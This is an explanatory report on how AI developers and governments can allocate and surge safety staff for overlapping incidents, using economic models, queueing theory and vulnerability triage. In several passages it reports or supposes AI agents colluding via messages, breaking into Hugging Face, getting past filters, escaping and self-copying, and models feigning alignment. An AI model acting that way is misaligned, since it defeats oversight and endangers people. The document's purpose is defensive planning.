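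The percentages are assumptions about a scenario, not forecasts. The 75 percent and the judgement behind the assumed effectiveness of safety research both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose that effectiveness so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. This implies that a year of safety research at its original 5 percent share reduces all later danger by nearly two thirds, which would be a remarkably large effect. If safety research is much less productive, the same compute reduces the danger much less, and it may be better to take that compute from customers than to slow capability research.

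The main version also assumes that the danger ends when capability research finishes, perhaps because an AI system still under control can help make its successors safe. In one variant where the danger continues, a constant plan with the same cost to customers leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. The plan still helps, but in that variant the risk stays very high whatever the regulator does.

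Gan also tests what happens when the regulator has to choose constant shares before knowing how safety research works. The regulator loses little by not knowing how productive the research is, at most 0.28 percentage points with the main assumptions and at most 1.13 points when Gan varies them. It loses much more by not knowing whether safety research also speeds up capability research, up to 5.9 points in the main case where customers can use the released compute. This is because such research delays progress less and harms customers less than the regulator expected, so the regulator could have chosen a larger share for it. Auditors therefore have another reason to look at what safety projects do, even when a company has labelled them honestly.

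The paper is a single-author preprint. The author used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and reports having checked all of it.

 Other economists have had little time to look for mistakes.

For a company with several incidents at once, the model's most important limit is that it contains only one danger. It doesn't give misuse by criminals and theft of model weights their own levels of risk or stocks of knowledge, so it can't divide safety staff between them. Someone could extend it by giving each risk a separate k and r, but the measurements would still be missing. Gan says that to test the model's predictions, researchers would need to measure, among other things, the rate at which particular safety work reduces assessed danger.

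### How much a whole country should spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of around $10 million that American policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. If the danger would arrive over the next 20 years, Jones calculates that spending 5 percent of national income a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works.

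He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of its national income to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large. In most scenarios in his fuller model, a country should spend at least 1 percent of its national income, even if it places no value on future generations.

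One percent of a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the American one, is $300 billion a year. At the invented cost of $2 million per specialist used earlier, that would pay for 150,000 AI safety specialists, far more than exist. The first few billion dollars might do a great deal of good, but after that the money would mostly raise salaries until universities and companies had trained more people. A country therefore can't turn Jones's percentage into safety capacity in one budget, though this doesn't refute him, because his answer depends on how effective the spending is.

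Jones considers a whole society and Gan a single developer, so their answers don't conflict. Jones asks how much is worth spending, while Gan takes a limit on the cost as given and asks who should bear it and when. Gan notes that Jones ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research, which would be one way to connect the two questions. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports that Jones worries both about people using AI to kill everyone, for example with an engineered virus, and about an AI system doing so itself. But the 5 percent is a total for AI risk and isn't divided between these two dangers.

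### Why competing companies spend too little

A developer that knew the best split might still not choose it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model several firms that each divide their resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would hurt everybody, including the firm's rivals.

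An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Two firms have an even chance of winning. Each values winning at 100 and would lose 200 in a catastrophe, whoever caused it. If only one firm moved some staff from speed to safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall by 2 percentage points, but that firm's chance of winning would fall by 5. It would gain 4 and lose 5, so it leaves the staff where they are. If both firms moved staff, the chance of catastrophe would fall by 4 points and their chances of winning would stay even, so each would gain 8.

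In the model, the problem gets worse as more firms share the same total resources, because each puts a larger part of its share into speed. When there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, separates the pressure to race into impatience, the harm that falls on others, and the contest itself.

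Gan's main model leaves out this pressure. It has one regulated developer, and the 12-month limit on delays represents a rival that never reacts. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model rivals that do react, but each firm chooses its split only once, so their model is less useful for deciding when to spend.

The race model gives some support to voluntary promises. If one firm convincingly commits to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, as UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains. Anthropic argued nearly the opposite when it dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, saying that if it paused, the least careful firms would set the pace. The effect of a promise depends largely on whether rivals believe it and how they react, and company policies so far provide little evidence about either. A common safety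 minimum would remove the need for companies to trust each other, provided that somebody checked compliance.

Limiting a company's total resources could backfire, though. In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, they can also make it safer, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. Shlegeris similarly argues that a careful developer in a hurry will put more into safety once additional speed is worth less to it. This is a reason to prefer limiting the share of compute that goes to capability research over limiting all of a company's compute, since the company could still use the rest of its chips for safety.

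## Why simultaneous incidents overload a team, and how to order them

A developer can divide its staff well on average and still fall badly behind, because incidents don't arrive at an even rate. A team that is idle in a quiet week can't save that time for a busy one, so queues form even when the team has more than enough hours over the year to handle every incident. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how long these queues get.

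### How delay grows with load

Suppose a developer has three response teams, and any of them can handle any incident. Incidents arrive at random and independently of one another. Each takes a team one month on average, though many are shorter and a few are much longer. The Erlang C formula, which comes from the planning of telephone exchanges, gives the chance that a new incident finds every team busy. If λ is the number of incidents a month, then for these three teams:

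T = (λ³ ÷ 6) × 3 ÷ (3 − λ)

C = T ÷ (1 + λ + λ² ÷ 2 + T)

Mean wait in months = C ÷ (3 − λ)

C is the chance that all three teams are busy, T is a step on the way to it, and 3 − λ is the teams' spare capacity. With 2 incidents a month, the calculation goes like this:

1. λ³ ÷ 6 is 1.33 and 3 ÷ (3 − 2) is 3, so T is 4.
2. The other terms are 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, so C is 4 ÷ 9, or 0.44.
3. Spare capacity is 1 incident a month, so the mean wait is 0.44 months, or about 13 days.

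| Incidents a month | Share of time each team is busy | Chance that all three are busy | Mean wait before work starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 percent | 9 percent | 0.05 months |
| 2 | 67 percent | 44 percent | 0.44 months |
| 2.4 | 80 percent | 65 percent | 1.1 months |
| 2.7 | 90 percent | 82 percent | 2.7 months |
| 2.9 | 97 percent | 94 percent | 9.4 months |

When incidents rise 35 percent, from 2 a month to 2.7, the wait becomes six times as long. The chance that every team is busy less than doubles, but spare capacity falls from 1 incident a month to 0.3, so a queue takes more than three times as long to clear. A manager who sees the teams busy 90 percent of the time may think there is still a comfortable margin. A fourth team would cut the wait at 2.7 incidents a month to 0.3 months, which is the basic argument for keeping some spare capacity.

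At 3 incidents a month or more, the formula gives no answer because the queue never stops growing. Something similar happened at the National Vulnerability Database, the American government's catalogue of software flaws. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. The database's analysts added details to nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear a backlog that dated from early 2024. In April 2026 the agency therefore moved all the backlogged flaws published before March into a "Not Scheduled" category and limited routine analysis to the entries that matter most. Users can request analysis of the rest by email.

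The three-team figures are invented, and AI developers don't publish how often incidents arrive or how long each one takes. If every incident took exactly a month, the waits would be roughly half as long but would still rise steeply near full load. Busy staff may also hurry, as the software company's code reviewers seem to have done, and some of the overload would then lead to careless work rather than longer waits.

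### One shared pool or a team for each risk

Now suppose the developer assigns each team only one risk, either misuse, security or capability concerns. OpenAI's separate leads for cyber, biology and AI self-improvement could work similarly if nobody moves staff between them. With 2 incidents a month spread evenly over the three risks, each team gets two thirds of an incident a month. An incident then waits an average of 0.667 ÷ (1 − 0.667), or 2 months, compared with 0.44 months in the shared pool.

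The total workload hasn't changed, but the wait is longer because a security incident may now sit in a queue while the misuse team has nothing to do.

Specialists usually work faster, though, and the total time to close an incident is what matters. In the shared pool, that averages 1.44 months, including both waiting and work. Separate teams would match this if each could close 1.36 incidents a month, which is 36 percent faster than the generalists. If 2.7 incidents arrived each month, the specialists would need to be only 17 percent faster, because working faster also creates spare capacity, which shortens waits most when there is little of it.

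A specialist's advantage of 36 percent is quite believable for work this technical. In some cases the generalist can't do the job at all, so adding that person to the pool makes it look larger without adding capacity.

Splitting the queue can also help when jobs differ greatly in length. *One at a Time?* (2026), a study of how emergency doctors take on patients, cites earlier research on hospitals with a separate fast track for minor cases and notes that this can shorten the wait for those patients. An AI company could do the same for simple reports of misuse, which would otherwise wait behind investigations that last for months. *Optimal Partition for Multi-Type Queueing System* (2021) reviews models that favour merging queues and others that favour separating them, so a manager shouldn't assume that merging is always right.

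A company can combine separate teams with some shared staff. *Queuing with future information* (2012) describes a system in which many stations each have their own queue, and a small part of the total capacity helps whichever queue is longest. As the stations get close to full load, delays grow far more slowly than they would without the shared capacity. That result is for a large number of stations, so three teams would gain less, but it suggests that a company could keep its specialists and train a few people to work in two teams.

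### When incidents have a common cause

One AI incident often makes another more likely, but the calculations so far assume that it doesn't. The overlapping incidents of 2026 are a good reason to doubt that assumption.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether AI safety methods would fail separately or together. Developers often rely on several layers of protection, hoping at least one will hold. If ten layers each failed 10 percent of the time, all ten would fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10 percent of the time if they failed under exactly the same conditions.

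Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as models that pretend to be aligned during training or a sudden jump in capability. Three of the techniques that need fewer resources have nearly the same weaknesses: training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. The same five conditions could defeat all three, and collusion between AI systems could also defeat the two that use AI supervisors. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model learns the wrong general lesson from its alignment training.

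Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on their judgement rather than on experiments. In their table, they rate one technique as safe from deception, although they write elsewhere that it may be prone to deception. They also study techniques that fail together, not how many incidents a company gets in a month. Still, their analysis bears fairly directly on simultaneous incidents. A developer uses much the same training for all its models, so a condition that defeats the training could cause trouble in several products and test environments at once.

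Suppose misuse, security and capability incidents each have a 10 percent chance of happening in a given month. If they are independent, all three happen in the same month about once in 83 years. Suppose instead that a shared fault has a 5 percent chance each month of causing all three, and that separate incidents are less likely, so each type still has a 10 percent chance overall. All three then happen together about once in 20 months. The average number of incidents is the same in both cases, so a manager who plans from averages would not see the difference.

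Incidents also wait longer when they arrive in clusters. If the three pooled teams still receive an average of 2 incidents a month, but in groups of three, the mean wait rises from 0.44 to 1.25 months. The teams can manage a single group if they are all free, but there is a 49 percent chance that another arrives within a month, when some of them are probably still busy with the first.

The developer might add a fourth team as spare capacity. If it assumed that incidents arrive independently, it would expect the wait to fall to less than three days. If they arrive in groups of three, the wait is about 11 days, roughly four times as long.

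Pooling also loses much of its advantage if each group contains one incident for every team, because one team is then less likely to be idle while another is busy. The average wait is still 2 months with separate teams, compared with 1.25 months in the pool. Specialists would then need to be only 11 percent faster to close incidents as soon as the pool does.

A common cause can also save work. If three incidents come from one badly configured test environment, staff only have to find and repair the fault once. But they must still trace what happened in each case, and they may not realise the cases are connected until they have investigated at least two.

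### Taking the costliest delay first

When incidents are waiting in a queue, a team can order them by estimating how much harm each one does per day of delay, dividing that by the days of work it needs, and starting with the highest result. Queueing theorists call this the cμ rule. It is better than always starting with the most serious incident, which can be a mistake if that incident takes a long time to resolve.

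Suppose incident A causes 10 units of harm a day until the team resolves it, which takes 10 days of work. Incident B causes 4 units a day and takes 2 days to resolve. Dividing daily harm by days of work gives 10 ÷ 10 = 1 for A and 4 ÷ 2 = 2 for B, so the team should start with B.

| Order | Cost of A | Cost of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B first | 12 days × 10 = 120 | 2 days × 4 = 8 | 128 |
| A first | 10 days × 10 = 100 | 12 days × 4 = 48 | 148 |

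Doing B first makes A wait 2 more days, which adds 20 to the total, while doing A first makes B wait 10 more days, which adds 40. The same comparison works for any number of incidents. If two adjacent incidents are in the wrong order, swapping them lowers the total, so the best order is the one in which no such swap would help.

Staff can apply the rule with rough estimates. B should go first unless it does less than 2 units of harm a day, half the estimate, or the work takes more than 4 days, twice the estimate. In a real emergency, some estimates will be off by more than a factor of two, so the team should redo the calculation when it learns more.

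The rule can also leave a big incident waiting for months if small ones keep arriving. A company could prevent this by setting a maximum wait for every incident, but the limit would make some other incidents wait longer.

### Why containment should usually come first

The cost-of-delay rule assumes that an incident does the same harm every day. But the harm can grow, for example when an intruder reaches more machines or an agent teaches other agents how to get past a filter. Suppose A's daily harm starts at 10 and grows by 10 percent a day, while B's stays at 4. Handling B first now leads to a total harm of 222, compared with 207 for handling A first. The order therefore reverses and A should go first, even though its harm on the first day is unchanged.

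Neither order is very good, because both leave one incident untouched while the team finishes the other. The team could instead contain both before investigating either. Containing an incident means stopping it from getting worse, for example by cutting a network connection, cancelling passwords or pausing a model. Suppose this takes one day for each incident, stops any growth and reduces the daily cost by 90 percent:

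1. The team contains A on day 1 and B on day 2, at a cost of 19 units.
2. It investigates B on days 3 and 4, while the two incidents cost another 2.8 units.
3. It investigates A on days 5 to 14, which costs 10 units more.

The total harm is about 32 units, less than a sixth of the harm from the better order without containment. The team finishes two days later, but little harm happens in the meantime.

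The argument is even stronger for irreversible harm. If somebody is about to copy a model's weights, the first day of delay may do no harm, but one more day may make the loss permanent. Average harm per day is therefore meaningless. Staff should estimate how long they have before the loss becomes permanent and contain the incident before then, even if it has done little harm so far.

Containment has drawbacks. Pausing a model can cut off paying customers, and wiping a machine can destroy evidence investigators need. Containment can also warn a human intruder, who may hurry to do more damage elsewhere. One day is also optimistic, since OpenAI took nine days to find and stop the last related model after linking its agents to the Hugging Face breach. Staff should therefore save the logs first and prefer measures they can easily undo. OpenAI's newer 30-minute rule for severe alerts follows this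 logic.

A contained incident still needs an investigation. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (2026) reports a warning from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) that fixing a flaw generally doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside.

### How CISA sorts software flaws

CISA uses a decision tree daily to triage software flaws. Analysts answer a few questions about a flaw, and the answers lead to one of four decisions instead of a numerical score. According to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created SSVC in 2019 with the agency's help, and CISA developed its own version from 2020.

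CISA (2022) defines the questions as follows:

- Exploitation: is there reliable evidence that attackers are using the flaw, only a publicly known method, or neither?
- Automation: could an attacker reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to breaking in?
- Technical impact: would the attacker get partial or total control of the software?
- Mission and well-being: how much do essential services depend on the software, and how badly could people be hurt? Analysts combine these two answers into low, medium or high.

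A flaw labelled "Track" needs no action now and can wait for a normal update, while one labelled "Track*" also needs closer monitoring. An "Attend" flaw needs attention from supervisors and should be repaired sooner than usual. An "Act" flaw needs attention from the organisation's leaders, who should have it repaired as soon as possible.

| Exploitation | Attack can be automated | Control gained | Mission and well-being | Decision |
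|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Partial | High | Track |
| None | Yes | Total | Medium | Track |
| None | Yes | Total | High | Attend |
| Active | No | Partial | Medium | Track |
| Active | Yes | Total | Medium | Act |

Of the tree's 36 possible combinations, half lead to Track and only four lead to Act, all with active exploitation, which keeps the list of urgent flaws short. The questions also cover both problems with the cost-of-delay rule. The automation question measures how fast the harm could spread, and any likely irreversible harm puts a flaw in the high category for mission and well-being.

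However, SSVC doesn't account for how long a fix takes. Analysts record how hard a repair would be, but this doesn't change the decision, so a one-hour fix and a two-month fix can have the same priority. A team with several flaws marked "Act" would still need the cost-of-delay rule to order them.

In June 2026, CISA ordered federal agencies to repair the riskiest security flaws quickly and let them defer others (CISA, 2026). The order uses four criteria: whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are known to have used the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. Mascellino (2026) explains in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* that general severity scores no longer determine which flaws agencies fix first.

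Agencies get three days to repair a flaw that meets at least three of the criteria, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on 'highest risk' vulnerabilities* (2026). Earlier deadlines averaged two to three weeks. When CISA examined one agency's flaws, only 1 percent needed the three-day repair and more than 60 percent could wait for the next system update. If other agencies are similar, they can use the time saved on less urgent flaws to make the faster repairs.

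CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. Tod Beardsley, who used to run that list, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline. The agencies have until about 7 December 2026 to comply, so it is too early to say whether he is right.

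There is also little published evidence that SSVC's decisions are better than an experienced analyst's. *Evaluation of the Draft Trees*, from CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon group that maintains SSVC, describes a small tabletop test of the first version. Its designers used a handful of software flaws that they chose for variety, not as a representative sample.

### What would have to change for AI incidents

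SSVC sorts software flaws, but AI companies often have to deal with a model's behaviour. NVIDIA argues that the identifiers for software flaws don't fit AI models, because most attacks on a model exploit the way it normally works. There may be no faulty line of code to repair. NVIDIA makes an exception for models deliberately sabotaged in training.

The question about exploitation causes the most trouble. The messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged in May 2026 involved no outside attacker, so an analyst following CISA's tree could not have reached Act and would probably have chosen Track. The tree also has no "unknown" option. CISA tells analysts to make the most reasonable assumption based on earlier events, but admits that this requires reliable historical evidence. Such evidence barely exists for a new kind of misbehaviour by a new model.

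A developer could adapt the questions in this way:

| SSVC question | Possible version for AI incidents |
|---|---|
| Are attackers using the flaw? | Has the behaviour happened on real systems, only in a test, or don't we know? |
| Can an attacker automate the attack? | Could other agents or copies of the model do the same? |
| How much control would the attacker gain? | Which systems, passwords and model weights could the agent reach? |
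| How hard is the repair? (recorded only) | Has somebody contained it? (changes the priority) |

With these questions, the May messages would have scored badly on the second and last rows, which might have led an alignment researcher to look at them. But nobody has tested this version, and it is easy to design questions that catch a known incident. The team also needs a default for "unknown" answers. Treating every unknown as the worst case would create more urgent work than the team could handle, so a sensible compromise is to contain an unfamiliar incident and give one person a day to find out more.

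CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* encourages organisations to build their own decision trees but advises keeping the existing definitions, so that different teams mean the same thing by the same word. A developer that needs a new question should therefore give it a new name instead of redefining an existing term such as "exploitation".

CERT/CC's own AI version, *AIVSS*, is an unfinished draft with three questions, which cover exploitation, the agent's power and independence, and how much damage it could do. It corrects the main weakness of CISA's tree by making the decision "immediate" if a very independent agent could threaten public safety or a whole organisation, even when nobody has exploited the flaw.

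The draft, however, may treat too many incidents as urgent. Only one of its 27 combinations leads to "defer", while 19 call for action outside the normal schedule. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* also recommends rating an agent's power once for the whole system, not separately for each flaw. A leading developer might reasonably give all its research agents the highest rating. More than half of the remaining combinations would then be "immediate", and staff would again have to choose among several urgent incidents by asking which are still spreading and how long each would take to handle.

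## Proposals for surge capacity

Even when staff handle incidents in the best order, some incidents have to wait unless more people are brought in. The most detailed plan for adding people is *Building AI surge capacity*, which the Institute for Law & AI wrote in 2025 with two other research groups, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Cambridge ERA. It examines how the United States government could put outside AI experts to work within days or weeks of a national security crisis.

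### Seven crises that need many of the same people

The Institute for Law & AI describes seven crises that it thinks could plausibly happen within two to five years:

- A company's public model works out secret details of American satellite coverage from unclassified sources.
- A military system that monitors threats raises false alarms and skips the checks that human analysts should make.
- A hostile state hides a backdoor in an AI system that defends the power grid.
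- An AI agent built for spying escapes during a test and copies itself across the internet.
- Hackers steal and publish the weights of a model that is good at biological design.
- An attacker gets round a model's safeguards and uses it to create a new pathogen.
- A drug discovery agent designs a toxic chemical and looks for people to tip it into a reservoir.

Each crisis comes with a list of the skills the government would need. Model evaluation and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) is on all seven lists, and foundational safety research is on six. The crises are presented separately, but the lists imply that any two at once would draw on the same evaluators, who are already scarce.

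A longer version of the power grid crisis shows how an attacker might deliberately time one emergency to coincide with another. Grid operators notice odd power flows while their AI defender reports that all is well. They can switch it off, which leaves each region with older, separate defences, or leave it on when it may be helping the attacker. The hostile state had invaded an American ally a week earlier, and analysts conclude that it chose its moment to divide the government's attention. Incidents can therefore cluster even without a common cause, because an opponent can wait until specialists are busy.

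### Why not hire them permanently?

The Institute for Law & AI argues that keeping hundreds of specialists on the federal payroll at competitive salaries would be too expensive, and probably impossible under the government's pay limits. It adds that people at the leading companies have the most current knowledge, and that a reserve can change its mix of skills as threats change. When the institute wrote, the American testing centre had just over 20 staff. The Department of Homeland Security had hired roughly 50 AI specialists in 2024, but some had already left.

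At the invented salary cost of $2 million each used earlier, a permanent team of 300 specialists would cost $600 million a year. That is enormous for the testing centre but small for the federal government, so cost is a weaker argument against a permanent team than it sounds. The UK institute already keeps a permanent team on government pay. A permanent team can also test models in quiet months, when reservists would be working at their other jobs.

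Pay limits are a better reason to have a reserve. In 2025, one of the main routes for hiring outside experts capped pay at about $163,000 a year, while top researchers at AI companies could earn seven or eight figures. The need for current knowledge is also a good reason, since an expert who left a developer two years ago may never have seen the kind of system that is now causing trouble. These are reasons to add a reserve to a permanent team, and the institute agrees that the government needs both.

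### From call-up to first day

Take an invented expert, an American citizen who studies the behaviour of AI agents at a for-profit developer and has never held a security clearance. The government wants her help with the power grid. It has three main ways to hire her quickly, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and each has a catch:

- The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities and nonprofits lend their staff to the government, but it excludes for-profit companies, so she isn't eligible.
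- A consultant appointment is open to anyone. But consultants may not do the work of an agency's regular employees or fill in during staff shortages, which is awkward if the agency is calling her because it is short of staff.
- A "critical hiring need" appointment has looser rules about the work, but lasts 30 days, with one possible extension of another 30.

The table compares her path under these rules with her path as a member of the proposed reserve. The hiring and clearance times come from the institute. The reserve times are rough guesses, because a real call-up would depend on rules that nobody has written.

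| Step | Starting from nothing | Already in the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 3 to 6 months | Done in advance |
| Top Secret clearance, with access to sensitive intelligence | 6 months to a year, or more | Done in advance |
| Badge, computer, accounts and basic training | A few weeks | Done in advance |
| Release by her employer | During hiring | 1 day |
| Check for conflicts of interest in this particular crisis | During hiring | 1 day |
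| Travel and briefing | 1 day | 1 day |
| Total | About 10 to 19 months, or 7 to 13 if hiring and clearance overlap | About 3 days |

If the agency used the 60-day appointment, her job could end four months before her clearance arrived. An interim clearance might save several months. One expert told the institute that the Defense Department had begun issuing interim clearances within days or weeks, but other agencies give people with these clearances so little access that they can hardly work.

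The reserve completes slow steps, such as security clearance, at a time when nobody is waiting for them, though it doesn't make them any faster. The government pays for these steps even if it never calls up a reservist. The expense is modest, since a first Top Secret clearance costs an agency a little over $5,000.

Some AI crises involve few state secrets, though. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach using a developer's own records, and they needed that developer's permission most. In a crisis like that, a reserve without a right to enter the company would save months of paperwork, but its experts would still have to wait for the company to let them in.

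### How the recommendations would work

The central proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps. A permanent office would recruit people by skill, arrange their security clearances and assign them to agencies. Members would keep their ordinary jobs and serve for up to 130 days a year, and their jobs would be protected as military reservists' are. They would train together, perhaps twice a year, possibly alongside the major AI conferences that many of them already attend.

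The Institute for Law & AI leaves open where the office should be. Homeland Security has the most relevant emergency powers, but several researchers at leading companies said they would be less willing to join a programme it ran. The White House has prestige, but its priorities change with each president. The testing centre has technical expertise but is very small and has little experience of crises. The Department of Energy seems a reasonable compromise because its laboratories already employ many scientists who do secret work, though emergencies aren't its main business.

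Standby contracts would be quicker to arrange than a corps. An agency would pay a company or an individual a retainer, complete the clearances, and then pay only for hours worked in a crisis. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already signs contracts for goods and services before disasters. Agencies could also add a crisis clause to existing contracts, so that contractors who already have clearances could switch tasks. Arranging this in advance matters because selecting a supplier under the normal federal rules can take up to two years.

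Paying a company to lend its staff gives it more reason to help than appealing to its sense of duty. But contractors may not make decisions on the government's behalf, and the agency must have employees who understand the subject well enough to challenge their advice, so an agency with no experts of its own can't rely on contracts alone.

The remaining recommendations would remove obstacles for both arrangements:

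- Stocktaking: each agency would list its own AI experts, including their clearances, since no complete list exists.
- Hiring powers: Congress would create a route specifically for AI crises. The government's personnel office could create a narrower one sooner, but it has little power to raise pay.
- Loans from companies: Congress could extend the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to for-profit employers. The Defense Department already has an exchange of this kind.
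- Clearance: AI experts would go to the front of the queue, agencies would accept each other's decisions, and officials would judge past drug use more consistently. Use within the past year often disqualifies an applicant, even where the applicant's state allows cannabis.
- Recruiters: agencies would hire people who know the field, because some excellent researchers have no advanced degree and an ordinary personnel office may reject them.

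Loans of staff from companies raise a worry about corporate influence. The institute suggests time limits, reports to Congress and a ban on policy work. It also advises against allowing loans only in declared emergencies, because the government could not then recruit anyone until it was too late. That advice seems right, although it makes the safeguards more important.

During the Cold War, the United States had a reserve of outsiders called the National Defense Executive Reserve, made up of business executives who would join the government in a national emergency. The government never activated it, and a 1983 audit found few members, patchy training, very little money and vague job assignments. No agency has a unit today. A new reserve could easily decline in the same way after two years without an emergency, so exercises and specific job assignments matter more than the number of members.

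### How the government would learn of a crisis

A reserve is of little use unless the agency in charge learns of incidents promptly. Work on this problem largely starts with *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024), which examines whether the federal government could detect, prevent and respond to a loss of control, the theft of a model's weights, and the use of a public model to make biological weapons. Later proposals add more specific duties and powers.

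Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, sets out the following procedure:

1. Before releasing an advanced model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat.
2. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in that argument.
3. The developer tells a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours of discovering the incident at the latest.
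4. The agency coordinates emergency containment if the incident calls for it.
5. The agency investigates the cause, with extensive access to the model and the developer's documents.
6. The agency can order every relevant developer to make the improvements that the investigation suggests.

A developer might claim that its model can't help a technically skilled person who lacks security training find and exploit software flaws. If such a person does so with the model's help, the developer would have to report it, even if it causes no damage. Ortega takes this approach from nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms, where regulators also collect reports of near misses. The definition is better than a list of harms because it covers unexpected events, and the developer's written claims already establish what counts as unexpected.

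It could also produce a large number of reports. Suppose developers find 30,000 suspicious episodes in a year and 1 percent of them weaken a claim. If an official spends two days on a first look at each of those 300 reports, that takes 600 days, or almost a year's work for three people. Similarly, an order to every developer can remove a common cause everywhere, but it also gives every developer's security team urgent work in the same week.

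The larger gap is that the duties apply only to models already available to the public. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so their developer would not have had to report them. Ortega notes that a developer could in principle write national security cases for internal use too. After the events of 2026, it is hard to see a good reason to exclude it.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, first released in November 2025) is more concerned with prevention. Chinese law divides an emergency into preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require threshold policies like those of the American developers, which would serve the preparation and monitoring phases. They compare their proposal to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, so it offers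 little help in deciding whom to call once an emergency has begun.

Under the EU's code of practice, developers estimate when their models might pass the highest level of risk they have defined. An office managing a reserve of safety staff could use those forecasts to recruit and train people months ahead.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the American security think tank CNAS, recommends regular exercises with companies and nonprofits, updated federal plans for responding to incidents, and a review after each incident. These measures are cheaper than a reserve and could start sooner. An exercise simulating two simultaneous crises would also show whether two agencies were planning to call the same people.

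By late 2026, governments had adopted more of the proposals for reporting than of those for providing help. The United States doesn't appear to have created a reserve corps or a national 24-hour duty to report. The EU's AI Office has powers much like the ones Ortega wanted, but European and US state rules mostly give developers longer than 24 hours to report. According to Zhang and colleagues, China added AI security to its national emergency plan in February 2025 and issued response guidelines with four severity levels that September. Of these measures, Britain's planned response unit comes closest to a team that could be sent to help.

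### Two reserves that already exist

The EU Cybersecurity Reserve is similar to the standby contracts. Under the EU's Cyber Solidarity Act, which took effect in February 2025, private security companies agree in advance to help governments and essential services after a serious cyberattack. In the United States, fire services and whole states lend each other people and equipment through mutual aid. All 50 states belong to the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which settles pay, liability and professional licences before a disaster.

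| | EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Mutual aid between American states |
|---|---|---|
| Who comes | Staff of private security companies | Public employees and National Guard troops |
| Size | €36 million over three years | About 66,000 people after hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005 |
| Activation | An answer to the request within 48 hours | Hours or days, once a governor has declared an emergency |
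| Record | Short, with little public evidence from a major attack | Decades of use, though some states waited a long time for repayment |

If a day of specialist work cost €2,000, an illustrative price, the European reserve's €12 million a year would buy 6,000 working days. That is only about as much work as 27 full-time specialists do in a year, for the whole EU.

Two of the law's rules would suit AI well. If nobody needs emergency help, the companies can spend the time they have sold on preventive work such as security testing. The law also sets criteria for ranking requests that arrive together: the severity of the incident, the importance of the organisation, the likely effects, the danger of spread to other countries, and what the victim has done to help itself. The proposed American corps would need a similar rule, or the most influential agency might get the best people.

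The supply of people who can help is a much bigger difference. Many companies can repair a hacked network, and most of them aren't victims of the attack, but very few people can explain why a leading model attacked somebody, and those who know that model best work for its developer.

American emergency services also have a method for working with strangers, the Incident Command System. California's fire services developed it after the wildfires of 1970, in which crews from different agencies used different job titles, radio practices and chains of command. Everyone now uses the same titles and follows one plan, and each supervisor directs between three and seven people. If several organisations have legal authority, their leaders agree on the plan.

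An AI company could adopt most of this in a month. Shared titles and a single plan might have helped OpenAI in July 2026, when the people repairing the damaged service didn't know what other staff had already learned about the agents' messages. But Buck, Trainor and Aguirre, who studied American search and rescue teams, concluded in 2006 that the system works best when the responders already form a community and the work is routine for them. An AI crisis would probably meet neither condition, which is another reason to hold joint exercises.

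Mutual aid also depends on some participants being unaffected by the emergency. When a hurricane hits Louisiana, fire crews in Ohio are free to help. A flaw in a widely used training method could affect every leading developer on the same day, and then none of them could turn to an unaffected one for help.

### Counting the same expert twice

The main objection to a reserve is that the experts a government would call work for the companies likely to be in the crisis. The government's plan and the company's plan therefore count on the same people.

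Suppose a reserve has 50 members. Three leading developers employ 10 each, and the other 20 work for universities, government-funded research centres and independent evaluators.

| Situation | Members who can come |
|---|---|
| A crisis outside the leading developers | 50 |
| A crisis at one leading developer | 40 |
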